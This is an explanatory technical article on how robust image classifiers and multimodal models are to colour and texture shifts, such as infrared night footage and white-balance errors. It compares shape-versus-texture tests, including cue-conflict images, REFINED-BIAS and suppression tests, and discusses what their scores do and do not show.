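# Robustness of vision models to colour and texture shifts

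## What colour and texture shifts are and why they matter to a vision model

Robustness to colour and texture shifts is the ability of a computer vision model to keep recognising objects when the colours or surface patterns in its images change but the objects stay the same. Many security cameras produce such a change every evening. By day, a filter in front of the sensor blocks infrared light so that the colours come out right. When the light fades, the camera moves the filter aside to let in near-infrared light, which passes through the sensor's red, green and blue filters alike, so the video turns grey. According to Axis' *IR in surveillance* (2026), a camera maker's white paper on its own products, a dark jacket can then come out much lighter than it looks to the eye, and plants look brighter because chlorophyll reflects near-infrared strongly. A guard watching the screen still recognises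 a man in a jacket beside a hedge, but software that learned from daytime footage may not.

A colour shift changes the colours of the images a model receives, and a texture shift changes surface pattern or fine detail. In both, the objects and their outlines stay the same. Real events mix the two. For example, a camera's switch to infrared at night is mostly a colour shift, but the picture can also lose sharpness because, as Axis explains, conventional lenses often focus near-infrared at a slightly different distance from visible light.

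### The models

An image classifier takes a picture and gives a probability to each label on a fixed list. Much of the research on colour and texture shifts uses classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. ImageNet's yearly competition used 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories (Baker, Lu and colleagues, 2018, *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*). Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the model's most probable label is the right one. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which the right label is among the five most probable. With 1,000 categories, random guessing would give a top-5 accuracy of 0.5%.

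For most of the 2010s, image classifiers were usually convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image in successive layers. Early layers respond to very small regions and deeper layers to larger ones, so the network can relate distant parts, such as a head and a tail, only in its later layers. The convolutional network usually tested is ResNet-50, which has fifty layers. A vision transformer instead cuts the image into patches, turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers), and can combine information from any of the patches from the first layer on.

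Engineers almost always train both kinds of network with data augmentation, which randomly changes the training images (for example by cropping, flipping, blurring or altering colours) but keeps their labels.

A large multimodal model, also called a VLM, LVLM or MLLM, takes images and text as input and answers in text. Its vision encoder, often a vision transformer, turns the image into vectors, which a language model processes along with the question. If the encoder loses a detail, any answer that depends on it is a guess. A monitor is any model, small or large, that processes a stream of images and raises an alarm or assigns a label for someone to act on. Shifts are a problem for monitors because a missed alarm is indistinguishable from the normal output when nothing has happened.

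### Where the shifts come from

In *Improving Semantic Coverage in AI Test & Evaluation through Generative Augmentation*, Hashemi, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) trained a small convolutional network to detect whether pictures from automatic wildlife cameras contain an animal. They measured its performance by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which runs from 0 to 1. A version trained only on daytime pictures scored 0.711 by day and 0.073 at night, when most of the pictures are greyscale infrared. A version also trained on night pictures scored 0.694 by day and 0.445 at night.

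Night changes more than colour, since different animals come out and an infrared lamp lights only what is near it. But Hashemi and colleagues also used an image-generating model to turn the daytime test pictures into imitation night pictures of the same scenes, and the day-only network scored just 0.100 on those. Most of the drop therefore probably comes from how the pictures look rather than what is in them, though the generator may have blurred some fine detail.

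Training sets make this worse by containing more daytime pictures than night ones. *ShadowWolf* (2025) describes 90,750 pictures of zoo wolves from an off-the-shelf surveillance camera, 88% of them daytime and 12% infrared. An uneven split can even make extra training harmful. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026), further training on a camera's own pictures made the model worse by more than 10% at six cameras. The paper traces those losses to mismatches between training and test pictures, for example mostly day in one set and mostly night in the other.

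**White balance.** A camera estimates the colour of the light and corrects for it, so that a white wall looks white under a bulb and under the sky. Any phone camera can get this wrong, which turns the whole picture orange or blue. People tend to throw such pictures away, so datasets built from the web contain few of them, as Afifi and Brown (2019) point out in *What Else Can Fool Deep Learning?*. They imitated the error on ImageNet's validation images, making ten versions of each (five colour temperatures, two finishing styles), and tested six well-known but now old networks on the results. ResNet-50 lost 11.1 percentage points of top-1 accuracy, and the other five lost between 10.2 and 11.2.

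A new light source multiplies an image's red, green and blue values by different amounts, so a pixel (R, G, B) becomes roughly (aR, bG, cB). *FLEX-LBP* (2026), a paper on texture recognition, reports this pattern in a test set with changed illumination. The researchers divided each colour channel by its own average over the image, which cancels the factors a, b and c. This raised accuracy on the set to 96.99%, but they had chosen the correction after studying that same set. It may not work as well on ordinary photographs. Afifi and Brown found similar corrections inadequate for finished camera images, because cameras apply nonlinear colour adjustments after white balance and multiplication cannot undo them.

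**Weather and season.** Daytime wildlife pictures look warmer in sunshine and cooler under cloud or rain, according to *Comparing fine-grained and coarse-grained object detection for ecology* (2024). Snow and bare trees change the contents of the scene as well as its colours. When Hashemi and colleagues grouped their wildlife pictures into six clusters by the network's internal representation, 79% of the pictures labelled "night" fell into a single cluster, as did 60% of those labelled "winter". The representation evidently encodes a lot about the conditions of the shot, which doesn't help in deciding whether there is an animal in it.

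*WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for changed conditions, includes wildlife camera photographs of 182 animal species, with separate cameras for training and testing. Models do poorly on photographs from new cameras, even after training on pictures from more than 200 others. Cameras differ in colour and illumination, but also in angle, background, vegetation and the mix of animals, so a drop in performance on this benchmark can't be attributed to a colour shift alone.

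Repainting a white van green changes its colour but not its outline, so it is an almost pure colour shift. Heavy JPEG compression is mainly a texture shift, because it smooths away fine detail and adds small blocky patterns.

### What counts as shape, texture and colour

The experiments need more precise definitions of shape, texture and colour than everyday speech provides. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) defines shape as the information in spatial arrangement and structural contours. Global shape is the object's overall arrangement and outline, and local shape is the contours of its parts. Texture covers repetitive patterns, rapid local variation and fine surface detail. Colour is the chromatic information separate from layout and texture, so a greyscale copy of a photograph loses its colour and keeps nearly everything else.

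*Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* describes experiments in which Baker and colleagues altered global and local shape separately, starting with silhouettes that convolutional networks had classified correctly. In one experiment, they scrambled the spatial relations between an object's parts, which destroyed the global shape but kept many of the local edges. Human accuracy fell to 28%, while the networks gave the same labels as before. In another, they kept the global shape and altered the local contours. People still recognised the objects easily, but the networks could no longer classify them.

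The border between local shape and texture is less settled. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, call a region a texture if its statistics stay the same from place to place, so a wall of bottles is a texture even though a single bottle is an object. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, use a broader definition that includes fur, small units that repeat across space, and surface noise. Yet every bottle in the wall has contours, which Burgert and colleagues would count as local shape. Some of the disagreement about what networks use comes from these differences in definition.

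### Why training need not teach shape

Training adjusts a classifier to make one number small. For N training images x with correct labels y, that number, the loss, is usually

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ),

where p(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the model gives to the correct label of image i. Suppose a model raises its probability for "lemon" from 0.5 to 0.9. The loss on that image drops from 0.69 to 0.11, whether the model got there by the outline of the fruit, its pitted skin or the fact that it is yellow. Nothing in the formula prefers one route. If lemons are yellow throughout the training set, yellow is a perfectly good cue, and it stays good on any test set that resembles the training set.

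Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the problem with a small network they trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Every star in the training set was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon at the top left or bottom right. The network could therefore tell them apart in at least three ways: by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the stars and moons to other places, because it had learned position. Tests on pictures that resembled the training set could not have revealed this. The same paper describes a similar failure with photographs, in which a classifier recognises cows on grass but fails on a cow at the beach.

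How far could a classifier get on ImageNet without global shape? Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built a network to find out and called it BagNet. They took ResNet-50 and replaced many of its 3×3 filters with 1×1 filters, so that no unit could see more than a small square of the image. BagNet then works in a few steps:

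1. It computes 2,048 features for each small patch.
2. A linear classifier turns those features into a score for every class.
3. It averages the scores over all the patches and converts the averages into probabilities.

BagNet averages its patch scores, so shuffling them does not change its output. It therefore cannot distinguish a car with its wheels underneath from one with its wheels on top.

In a comparison by Geirhos and colleagues, BagNet reached 70.0% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet using patches of 9×9 pixels, each about 0.16% of the area of a 224×224 image. Accuracy rose to 80.3% with 17×17 patches and 86.4% with 33×33 patches, compared with 92.9% for a standard ResNet-50. The patches that carried the most evidence were sometimes not part of the object. Brendel and Bethge found that BagNet often identified the tench, a large fish, by human fingers against a greenish background, because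 anglers like to be photographed holding one up.

The result shows that small patches contain enough information to classify most ImageNet images, but not that an ordinary ResNet-50, which has access to the whole image, ignores its overall structure. Brendel and Bethge did find some evidence of such behaviour in VGG-16, an older convolutional network whose accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4% when they scrambled images into texture-like versions of themselves. They found more interaction between distant parts of the image in deeper, more accurate networks.

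Convolutional networks can learn overall shape, even though BagNet does well without it. Hermann and colleagues trained two convolutional networks on pictures of a large letter made of small copies of a different letter. The networks were at least as accurate when trained to identify the large letter as when trained to identify the small ones. They concluded that the preference for texture comes mainly from training on ImageNet and much less from the architecture. If they are right, different training images should produce a different preference, and most attempts to reduce the preference for texture are based on this hope.

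### The shape hypothesis and the texture hypothesis

By 2018 there were two accounts of how convolutional networks recognise objects, which Geirhos and colleagues named the shape hypothesis and the texture hypothesis. According to the shape hypothesis, a network combines edges into parts, such as wheels and windows, and parts into whole objects, such as cars. The evidence for it included visualisations in which deep layers pick out object parts, and a result of Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck, cited by Baker and colleagues, that networks could name about 40% of plain silhouettes. The texture hypothesis holds that surface texture matters more to these networks than global shape. The evidence for it was that networks still classified images after a texture algorithm had destroyed the global arrangement, that they did poorly on sketches, and the results from BagNet. Geirhos and colleagues then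 tested networks on images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, and the networks mostly named the texture. For some years that seemed to settle the question. But in 2025 Burgert and colleagues, who suppressed one cue at a time instead, concluded that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, and that modern training or newer architectures reduce this reliance considerably. Their finding is closer to what Baker and colleagues had proposed in 2018 than to either the shape or the texture hypothesis.

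Making a model robust starts with measuring what it relies on, because a model that relies on colour needs different training from one that relies on fine detail. The next steps are to choose the training and then check how it affects accuracy on ordinary images. Results from ImageNet classifiers may not carry over to a large multimodal model, which learned from different data with different objectives, so the tests have to be repeated on that model. A monitoring system also needs testing on images from its own camera, including those taken at night.

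## Testing whether a model prefers shape or texture

One way to test whether a classifier prefers shape or texture is to give it an image in which the two conflict, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People call it a cat. An ordinary ResNet-50 gives "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%, and no kind of cat is among its top three answers. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues built a test from 1,280 of these cue-conflict images. Researchers still use its score, the shape bias, but a 2026 critique found serious faults in both the images and the score's formula.

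### How the cue-conflict test works

Geirhos and colleagues first tried silhouettes and line drawings, which have an outline but almost no texture. The networks did much worse than people on both. This was hard to interpret, because the networks had trained only on photographs, and they might have failed on any image that looked so different. Cue-conflict images look more like photographs and contain both cues, so the answer indicates which cue the network followed. The test has five steps:

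1. Choose 16 everyday categories: five animals (cat, dog, bear, bird and elephant), five vehicles (car, truck, bicycle, boat and airplane) and six household objects (chair, clock, bottle, knife, oven and keyboard). Collect ten photographs of objects on a white background for each, and three photographs of textures. An animal's texture is a patch of its skin or fur, and a bottle's is a picture full of bottles. Replace any photograph that one of the tested networks gets wrong.
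2. Combine an object photograph with a texture photograph by style transfer.
3. Make five images for each of the 16 × 16 pairings of a shape category with a texture category, which gives 1,280. In 80 of them the two categories are the same, so leave those out of the analysis.
4. Have people and networks assign each image to one of the 16 categories.
5. Count the answers that match the shape and the answers that match the texture.

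Style transfer uses a network that has already learned to classify photographs. The program adjusts the pixels of a new image little by little until two things hold. The network's responses to the new image must resemble its responses to the object photograph, which keeps the layout. The correlations between those responses must also match the ones from the texture photograph. If Fᵢₖ is the response of filter i at position k, the correlations are

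Gᵢⱼ = Σₖ Fᵢₖ Fⱼₖ.

G sums over all positions, so it records which filters respond together but not where. This is consistent with Geirhos and colleagues' definition of texture.

In the human version, ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second, followed by a pattern of noise, and had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The instructions they received did not mention shape or texture. For the networks, the researchers mapped ImageNet's labels to the 16 categories (a tabby cat counts as a cat). Hermann and colleagues, who later ran the same test, added up the probabilities of all the labels in each category and chose the category with the largest sum.

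The score is

shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture),

where N_shape is the number of answers that name the shape category and N_texture the number that name the texture category. Any other answer drops out. For example, a ResNet-50 that Hermann and colleagues trained named the shape on 11.7% of the images and the texture on 48.4%. Its shape bias was therefore 11.7 / 60.1, or 19.5%, and the other 39.9% of its answers had no effect on the score.

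### The original results

People had a shape bias of 95.9%, while AlexNet (42.9%), GoogLeNet (31.2%), ResNet-50 (22.1%) and VGG-16 (17.2%) all leaned towards texture. These networks date from 2012 to 2015, so their scores are now mostly of historical interest. Geirhos and colleagues also found that a ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet reached 81%, which shows that a network's score can change a great deal with its training images.

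Geirhos and colleagues ran several controls. A network trained on a different photograph collection, Open Images, had a similar preference for texture. The preference was weaker when they skipped style transfer and filled an object's silhouette with a texture, though they considered those images harder to interpret. They also told ten new participants to ignore the shape and click on the texture. The participants still chose the shape much of the time, which the researchers took as a sign of how hard it is for people to disregard shape.

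Another explanation is that people couldn't tell what the textures were. Hermann and colleagues reanalysed the data from that control and found that participants had named the texture correctly on only 14.2% of the images, compared with 6.25% expected from guessing. Geirhos and colleagues had themselves noted that a substantial fraction of the images seemed hard for both people and networks to recognise.

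The networks' shape-bias scores also varied between trained copies of the same architecture. The original AlexNet and VGG-16 came from Caffe, an older software library. When Geirhos and colleagues later tested versions from PyTorch, a newer library, AlexNet's score dropped from 42.9% to 25.3% and VGG-16's from 17.2% to 9.2%. AlexNet's large lead over ResNet-50 shrank to about three points. A shape-bias score therefore describes one trained copy of a network, and it's risky to quote it as a property of the architecture.

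Papers also summarise the score differently. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) uses the same formula but calculates a score for each category and reports the median. If three categories scored 10%, 20% and 90%, the median would be 20% and the mean 40%, so two papers can report different numbers for identical answers.

### Problems with the images

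Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, examined the cue-conflict test and proposed a replacement called REFINED-BIAS. They first checked whether people can recognise the cues. In a web survey, 22 people saw ordinary photographs of each class, then tried to name both the shape and the texture in cue-conflict images. They named the shape correctly 78% of the time and the texture 42% of the time.

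The participants also disagreed with one another. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement between several people beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ),

where P is how often two people give the same label to an image and Pₑ is how often they would do so by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. It was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. If people used all 16 labels equally often, a kappa of 0.29 would mean that two of them agreed on the texture only about a third of the time. It's hard to say that a network "prefers" texture over shape in the way people prefer shape, if people can't make out the texture.

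The two cues can also differ greatly in strength within an image, because style transfer has no setting that guarantees an even mix. Kim and colleagues show a keyboard with elephant texture in which the keyboard is barely visible, and a bear with clock texture in which they could no longer see the bear. A network that answers "elephant" to the first image may just be naming the only thing visible, rather than showing a preference for texture.

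They next checked whether style transfer separates shape from texture. They compared many networks' class-by-class accuracy on cue-conflict images with the same networks' accuracy on plain silhouettes and edge drawings. Accuracy on the "shape" of the cue-conflict images correlated with accuracy on edge drawings but not on silhouettes, so the shape half of the test reflects local contours more than overall form. Accuracy on the "texture" also correlated with the shape measures, which suggests that some shape leaks into the texture, as when a picture full of clocks contains many round outlines.

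Burgert and colleagues objected in 2025 that the texture covers the background as well as the object, and that people answered by clicking on silhouette icons. Hermann and colleagues worried that style transfer relies on a network trained on ImageNet, and that the test images are therefore not independent of the models being tested.

### Problems with the score

Even with perfect images, the formula would ignore how often a model names either the shape or the texture. Kim and colleagues compare a model that names the shape on 8% of the images and the texture on 2% with another that names them on 80% and 20%. The first has a shape bias of 8 / (8 + 2) = 80%, and the second 80 / (80 + 20) = 80%. The scores match, although the first model recognises shape far less often and names neither the shape nor the texture on 90% of the images.

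The same weakness makes progress hard to judge, because a model's shape bias rises if the model gets worse at recognising texture. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with about half of the training images passed through a Sobel filter, which turns an image into a map of its edges. The shape bias rose from 19.5% to 24.8%, mostly because the network named the texture less often. The share of images on which it named the texture fell from 48.4% to 38.9%, while the share for shape rose only from 11.7% to 12.8%. Top-1 accuracy on ImageNet also fell by more than five points.

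Kim and colleagues' last objection is that the test counts only 16 categories as answers. If a network ranks rabbit first and cat second for a cat-shaped image, the test ignores rabbit, which is not one of the 16, and records the answer as "cat". On cue-conflict images, convolutional networks trained on ImageNet averaged 20% accuracy for shape and 30% for texture when only the 16 categories counted, but 4% and 21% when all the labels did. With all the labels available, these networks mostly choose neither the shape nor the texture, so the usual score depends on what they would have chosen if their first answer had been unavailable.

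The short list mainly inflates how much a network appears to recognise, and its effect on the ratio itself is often small. In Kim and colleagues' own results, ResNet-50 has a shape preference of 0.22 with the short list and 0.19 with the full one. The short list is also reasonable because people had only 16 icons to click on, and a comparison between people and networks should offer both the same choices.

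### Measuring each cue separately

Each test image in REFINED-BIAS contains either a shape or a texture, rather than conflicting cues from both, and the model gets separate scores for shape and texture. Of the 20 classes, ten are identified by shape (such as clock, hourglass and iPod) and ten by texture (such as strawberry, cheetah and brain coral). Each class has 300 source photographs, most from the web.

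To make a shape image, the program cuts out the object, blurs its interior to suppress the texture, and draws the remaining contours in white on black. To make a texture image, it crops small patches of four sizes from inside the object, away from its edges, and rearranges them so that none of the object's shape remains. People then checked the images and removed the bad ones, although the main conclusions were the same without this step. In a survey of 66 people on the finished images, the average participant correctly named 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures. Kappa was 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture.

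The score is the mean reciprocal rank. The model ranks all its labels from most to least probable, and the tester looks up the rank of the correct one. First place earns 1, second place 1/2, third place 1/3 and so on, and the score is the average over the N images of that kind:

sensitivity = (1/N) Σ 1/rᵢ,

where rᵢ is the rank of the correct label for image i. If the correct label comes first on one image, second on another and fourth on a third, the sensitivity is (1 + 1/2 + 1/4) / 3 = 0.58. Top-1 accuracy on the same three images would be 0.33, and it would still be 0.33 if the second and third labels had dropped to hundredth place. The mean reciprocal rank would then fall to 0.34. It rewards near misses, and it doesn't restrict the model to a short list.

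Shape sensitivity is this average over the shape images, and texture sensitivity is the average over the texture images. Kim and colleagues still compute a preference by dividing shape sensitivity by the sum of the two, but they advise reading it together with the sensitivities.

BagNet cannot relate distant parts of an outline, so a shape test on which it did well would be suspect. With 9×9 patches, its shape sensitivity was 0.05 and its texture sensitivity was 0.72. With 33×33 patches, they were 0.24 and 0.80.

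### Adversarial training and other training methods

The cue-conflict test and REFINED-BIAS differ most clearly on adversarial training, in which a network trains on images with tiny changes chosen to make it fail, so that it learns to resist such attacks. Kim and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with 31 specially trained ones, 12 of them adversarially trained. Adversarial training raised shape preference in the cue-conflict test more than methods designed to teach shape did, but it had no significant effect on preference in REFINED-BIAS (p = 0.49).

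The separate shape and texture scores are more informative than the p-value. All 12 adversarially trained models had lower texture sensitivity than the ordinary ResNet-50, and nine also had lower shape sensitivity. The table compares one of these models with three others from Kim and colleagues' results. "Recipe A1" is a modern training recipe that includes blending pairs of training images.

| Model | Shape bias (cue conflict, short list) | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
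|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| ResNet-50, recipe A1 | 0.21 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training (ε = 5) | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| BagNet, 33×33 patches | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.80 |

Someone choosing a model by its cue-conflict score would pick the adversarially trained one over recipe A1. However, the adversarially trained model is worse than the ordinary ResNet-50 at recognising both contours and textures, while A1 is much better at both.

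The formula can't account for all of this. The same kind of ratio computed from the adversarially trained model's sensitivities is 0.46, so the images must be responsible for most of the difference. A possible reason is that style transfer puts much of its texture into fine detail that adversarial training teaches a network to ignore, whereas the textures in REFINED-BIAS come from real photographs. Kim and colleagues did not test that. The cue-conflict result may still hold, since these networks do tend to follow the shape when a stylised image contains both cues, but they have not become better at recognising shapes.

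Small differences in sensitivity are less reliable. Shape sensitivity was 0.67 with the mildest adversarial training (ε = 0.05), then 0.51 and 0.57 at the next two levels (ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.25). There is no obvious reason for shape recognition to fall and then recover. Each figure comes from a single trained model, so a gap of several hundredths may be due only to chance in training.

Kim and colleagues offer the comparison of training methods as evidence that their test works. They predicted that shape preference would increase with training on shape-focused images, distorted textures or mixed images, and with contrastive learning, which teaches a network to treat altered copies of an image as the same. They predicted that adversarial training would not increase it. The REFINED-BIAS results matched all five predictions. In the cue-conflict test, shape-focused training had no significant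 effect, and all eight models trained on mixed images scored slightly below the ordinary ResNet-50.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The researchers made the predictions themselves, and the one about adversarial training is debatable, since earlier studies had linked such training to shape bias. The groups are also small. Only three models had shape-focused training, and although all three scored above the ordinary ResNet-50 in the cue-conflict test, the difference was not statistically significant. Kim and colleagues report that Burgert and colleagues' suppression test fails the same comparison, but that test measures how much accuracy a model loses when a cue is missing, which needn't follow the same pattern as a preference. The table of individual models supports separate scores better than the five predictions do.

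### Image encoders trained on captions

The CLIP model learns to match images with their captions, and OpenCLIP is a family of openly available versions. Large multimodal models often use encoders of this type to process images. Captions mention objects much more often than surface patterns, so many researchers expect these encoders to lean towards shape.

Kim and colleagues tested three OpenCLIP encoders. They left each encoder unchanged and trained a linear classifier on its output to predict ImageNet labels. The cue-conflict test showed a significant shape preference in only one of the three (p = 0.28, 0.04 and 0.57), while REFINED-BIAS showed one in all three (p ≤ 0.002). For DINOv2, a family of encoders trained on images without captions, both tests showed a shape preference in every encoder tested.

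The OpenCLIP result fits what people expected, but it depends on treating a preference of 0.5 as neutral. On REFINED-BIAS the shapes and the textures come from different classes, so a model could score above 0.5 because clocks and hourglasses are easier to recognise than dishrags and coral. People found the shapes easier, identifying 99% of them and 87% of the textures. The result also comes from an encoder with a linear classifier attached, and the language model in a multimodal model may use the encoder's output differently.

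### Does shape preference go with accuracy?

Two studies that used cue-conflict images found opposite relationships between shape bias and accuracy. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, compared 48 ResNet-50 models that differed only in their training. Models with a higher shape bias had lower ImageNet accuracy, with hardly any exceptions. *Connecting metrics for shape-texture knowledge in computer vision* (2023) covers a more varied set of models, with accuracies from about 60% to 90%, and reports that accuracy was higher in models with a higher shape bias. Most of its models with a shape bias above 40% had an accuracy above 80%.

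Shape bias can be associated with either lower or higher accuracy, depending on which models are compared. Among models with the same architecture, methods that increase shape bias may reduce accuracy, while newer architectures may have both stronger shape bias and higher accuracy. Kim and colleagues reproduced both patterns with cue-conflict images: accuracy rose with texture preference when they varied the training of a ResNet-50, and with shape preference when they varied the architecture. Adversarial training probably explains much of the first pattern, since it raises the cue-conflict score and tends to lower clean accuracy.

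On REFINED-BIAS, a stronger shape preference went with higher accuracy in both comparisons. The more accurate ResNet-50 models were more sensitive to both shape and texture, as were the more accurate models within the OpenCLIP and DINOv2 families. So the stronger shape preference of the more accurate models generally did not come with lower sensitivity to texture.

Convolutional networks of different architectures are an exception. From VGG-11 to the deeper VGG-19, top-1 accuracy rose from 70.4% to 74.2% and shape sensitivity from 0.45 to 0.61, but texture sensitivity fell from 0.74 to 0.62. Kim and colleagues suggest that this may be due to the size of the image region that affects a single unit. Networks with larger regions had higher shape sensitivity and lower texture sensitivity, with rank correlations above 0.9 in absolute value, but they note that this doesn't establish a cause.

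Swin and CMT, two transformers that combine local detail with information from the whole image, had higher shape sensitivity than a plain vision transformer (for the larger versions, 0.80 and 0.89 compared with 0.72). The cue-conflict test had not shown this advantage.

These results don't show that teaching a model shape will make it more accurate. The sensitivities are a kind of recognition score on ImageNet classes, so a model that is better at ImageNet will tend to score higher on both. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images is a poor guide to performance after a colour or texture shift. Gavrikov and Keuper also tested their 48 models on corrupted images, sketches and adversarial attacks, and concluded that neither shape bias nor the other biases they measured could predict performance across all of these.

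Quantisation stores a network's numbers with fewer bits so that it needs less memory. When Kim and colleagues reduced ResNets step by step from 32 bits to 2, accuracy and sensitivity to both shape and texture fell, but the cue-conflict shape preference rose. A tester who had only this preference ratio could mistake a damaged network for one that had learned to use shape.

### Limits of the replacement

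REFINED-BIAS works only with classes that have a distinctive shape or a distinctive texture. When Kim and colleagues added less distinctive classes, the four kinds of training that should have raised shape preference had no significant effect, while adversarial training, which should have had no effect, had a significant one. They see this as a reason to choose the classes carefully. But many everyday objects, such as vans and jackets, come in many colours and materials, so a score on hourglasses and strawberries may not apply to them.

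White contours on a black background don't capture depth or the effect of a different viewpoint, and Kim and colleagues accept that the textures may still give some impression of shape. The contour drawings also look very different from photographs, which is why Geirhos and colleagues turned to style transfer. Convolutional networks trained on ImageNet recognised 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures on average, far better than on cue-conflict images. A low shape sensitivity could still partly reflect unfamiliarity with line drawings.

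REFINED-BIAS does not analyse colour. Its shape images have none, and the procedure for making its texture images has no step that removes it. A network that recognises rearranged patches of strawberry may be using the seeds, the red, or both. The results therefore don't show whether a model is robust to a colour shift.

### What to report

A tester should report shape sensitivity and texture sensitivity as two separate numbers, and give their ratio only alongside them. For cue-conflict images, the tester should report the share of images on which the model named the shape and the share on which it named the texture, as Hermann and colleagues did in 2019. Subtracting both shares from 100% gives the share of other answers. If that share is large, the ratio describes only a minority of the images.

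The report should also state which labels the model could choose from, how the testers averaged over classes, which trained copy of the model they used, and how they prepared the images. These details can change the result. A ResNet-50 trained with the A3 recipe has a shape bias of 0.13 in Gavrikov and Keuper's results and 0.19 in Kim and colleagues' results, although both appear to have used the same weights and images. To show whether new training helped, the report should give the two sensitivities from before and after the training, ideally with several training runs of each. A large multimodal model that answers in text may not produce the ranking of labels needed to compute a reciprocal rank, in which case the testers can report accuracy on the shape images and on the texture images instead.

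## Testing how much a model relies on shape, texture and colour by removing each

A classifier can give more weight to texture than to shape and still classify an image correctly when the texture is removed. Suppose a network adds up points for each class, and a photograph of a cat earns "cat" 3 points for the fur and 2 for the outline. If the fur is replaced with elephant skin, the 3 points go to "elephant", which wins. If the fur is smoothed away instead, "cat" still wins with the 2 points for the outline, because no other class scores more than 1.

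A cue-conflict test measures preference. A suppression test measures reliance: it weakens one cue in ordinary photographs, leaves the others in place, and records how much accuracy the model loses. The score is

relative accuracy = accuracy on altered images / accuracy on the originals.

A model that gets 95% of the original images right and 76% of the altered copies has a relative accuracy of 0.80. This is closer to what a camera operator needs to know than accuracy on images that mix one object's shape with another's texture, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, because real video does lose its colour at night.

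Neither test can show that a network has failed to learn a cue, because a network may encode an object's shape and still classify it by texture. In *Shape or Texture*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) examined the internal representations of convolutional networks and found that they learn most of their shape information in the first few epochs of training and hold it largely in the last few layers.

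### Three objections to cue conflict

In a talk at NeurIPS 2025, Burgert and colleagues proposed replacing the cue-conflict test with a suppression test. They objected to the cue-conflict test's silhouette icons and textured backgrounds, and also to its textures, which contain more than texture. A "chair" texture also includes the chairs' colours and the contours of their legs and backs, so a network that answers "chair" could be using any of these.

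The silhouettes can only have affected the human score. The background matters because a convolutional network pools evidence from the whole image, so a textured background adds to the evidence for the texture class. A control by Geirhos and colleagues gives this objection some support. When they textured only the object's silhouette, they found a weaker preference for texture. Burgert and colleagues also objected more broadly that the test leaves out colour, and that a model may follow one of two conflicting cues because that cue is conspicuous, not because the model needs it.

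### How the suppression test works

The test uses the same 16 everyday categories as the cue-conflict test, with 50 photographs of each from ImageNet's validation set. Each photograph appears in its original form and in four altered versions:

1. **Without global shape.** The program cuts the image into a 3×3 grid and shuffles the squares, which are about 75 pixels wide.
2. **Without local shape.** It does the same with a 6×6 grid. The squares are now about 37 pixels wide, so the cuts run through the contours of most parts.
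3. **Without texture.** It smooths the image with a bilateral filter.
4. **Without colour.** It converts the image to greyscale.

A bilateral filter replaces each pixel p with a weighted average of the pixels q around it:

I′(p) = (1/W) Σ I(q) · exp(−|p − q|² / 2σₛ²) · exp(−|I(p) − I(q)|² / 2σ꜀²),

where I is the pixel's colour, W is the sum of the weights, and σₛ and σ꜀ set how quickly the weight falls with distance and with difference in colour. A pixel at the edge of a white mug averages mostly with the rest of the mug, and much less with the dark table behind it. The edge survives while the fine detail on either side blurs.

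Twenty people took part. They saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a flash of noise, and then chose from the 16 category names or clicked "not clear". The names replaced the silhouettes that Burgert and colleagues had objected to. Nobody saw two versions of the same photograph, since recognising one would have given away the other. The networks classified the same images, and their answers counted as correct only if the right category had a total probability above 0.5.

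### Checking what each filter removes

Burgert and colleagues checked the filters with four measurements. For texture, they measured how much brightness varies within small windows and how much of the image's energy lies in fine detail. For shape, they compared the edges of the altered image, and the direction and steepness of its brightness changes, with those of the original. The table gives the average of the two texture measurements and the average of the two shape measurements, where 1 means no change.

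| Treatment | Texture remaining | Shape remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Bilateral filter | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| Median filter | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Box blur | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Non-local means denoising | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Shuffled squares (6×6) | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| Rotated squares (6×6) | 1.00 | 0.29 |

The bilateral filter is a reasonable compromise, since stronger smoothing filters also destroy much of the shape. But it leaves about half of the texture, while shuffling leaves less than a fifth of the shape. If a network's performance drops more under shuffling, the reason may be that shuffling removes more of the shape than the filter removes of the texture.

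The texture score of 1.00 after shuffling also doesn't prove that shuffling left texture unchanged. Shuffling adds sharp cuts to the image, which count as fine detail, but the formula caps the score at 1, so it can't show an increase.

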